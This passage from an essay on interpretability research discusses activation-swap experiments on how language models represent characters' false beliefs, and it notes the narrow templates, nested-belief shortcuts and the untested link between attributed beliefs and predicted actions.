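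Researchers who look only for linear directions could miss a belief variable that the network stores in another form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable stored in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks have done so. That is mildly reassuring, but researchers have mostly looked for linear directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

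### Kept, or absorbed into something more general

The activation swaps support the claim that language models represent belief as a variable. The belief a model attributes depends on which character the question names and what that character saw, and changing the right activations changes the answer. The attributed belief can also differ from what is true in the same text. These findings go well beyond what probes had established, and they make it hard to argue that capable models merely complete familiar stories, at least for stories as simple as these.

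The same findings suggest that most of the mechanism isn't specific to minds. Models also use order labels to keep track of which cup is blue and which bowl is green. The slot holds both facts and beliefs, and the routers for stated beliefs resemble those for the past. Small language models seem to handle pictures and stated beliefs as versions of the same task, unlike the autistic children who succeeded with photographs but not with false beliefs. A general mechanism can still count as representing belief when it tracks what Anna believes, because the criteria concern what a variable does.

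If any step distinguishes belief from other departures from reality, it is probably working out what someone thinks from what she saw. A painting doesn't change when somebody looks out of the window. Steele and colleagues found that the directions for inferred beliefs also control the inferred contents of paintings almost perfectly, but this concerns where the model represents the result, not how it computes it. Neither preprint located the components that turn visibility into belief, so swaps have explained this step least.

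The tests are also narrow. The stories come from a few templates, and the answers are nearly always a color or a drink. The characters' beliefs are all-or-nothing, so the experiments don't show how a model would represent someone who is 70% sure. Nested beliefs are even harder to test. In one of the belief preprint's examples, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which performs swaps on the larger models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, counts a nested question as solvable by a shortcut if its answer is also what the innermost person believes. Ben believes the cup is blue, so a model could answer correctly by ignoring Anna.

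The most important gap is that none of the swap experiments on Bob, Carla and Anna had the model predict what a character would do, so none tested whether the attributed belief combines with a goal. An intervening variable is useful when it feeds many predictions, but Steele and colleagues found reason to doubt that this happens, using a simpler task. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. Directions that completely controlled which color the model reported had no effect on who it said should receive the object. Other directions completely controlled the recipient but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, and the task did not involve predicting anyone's behavior. But if attributed beliefs work the same way, the directions that control what a model says Anna thinks may have little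 influence on what it predicts she will do.
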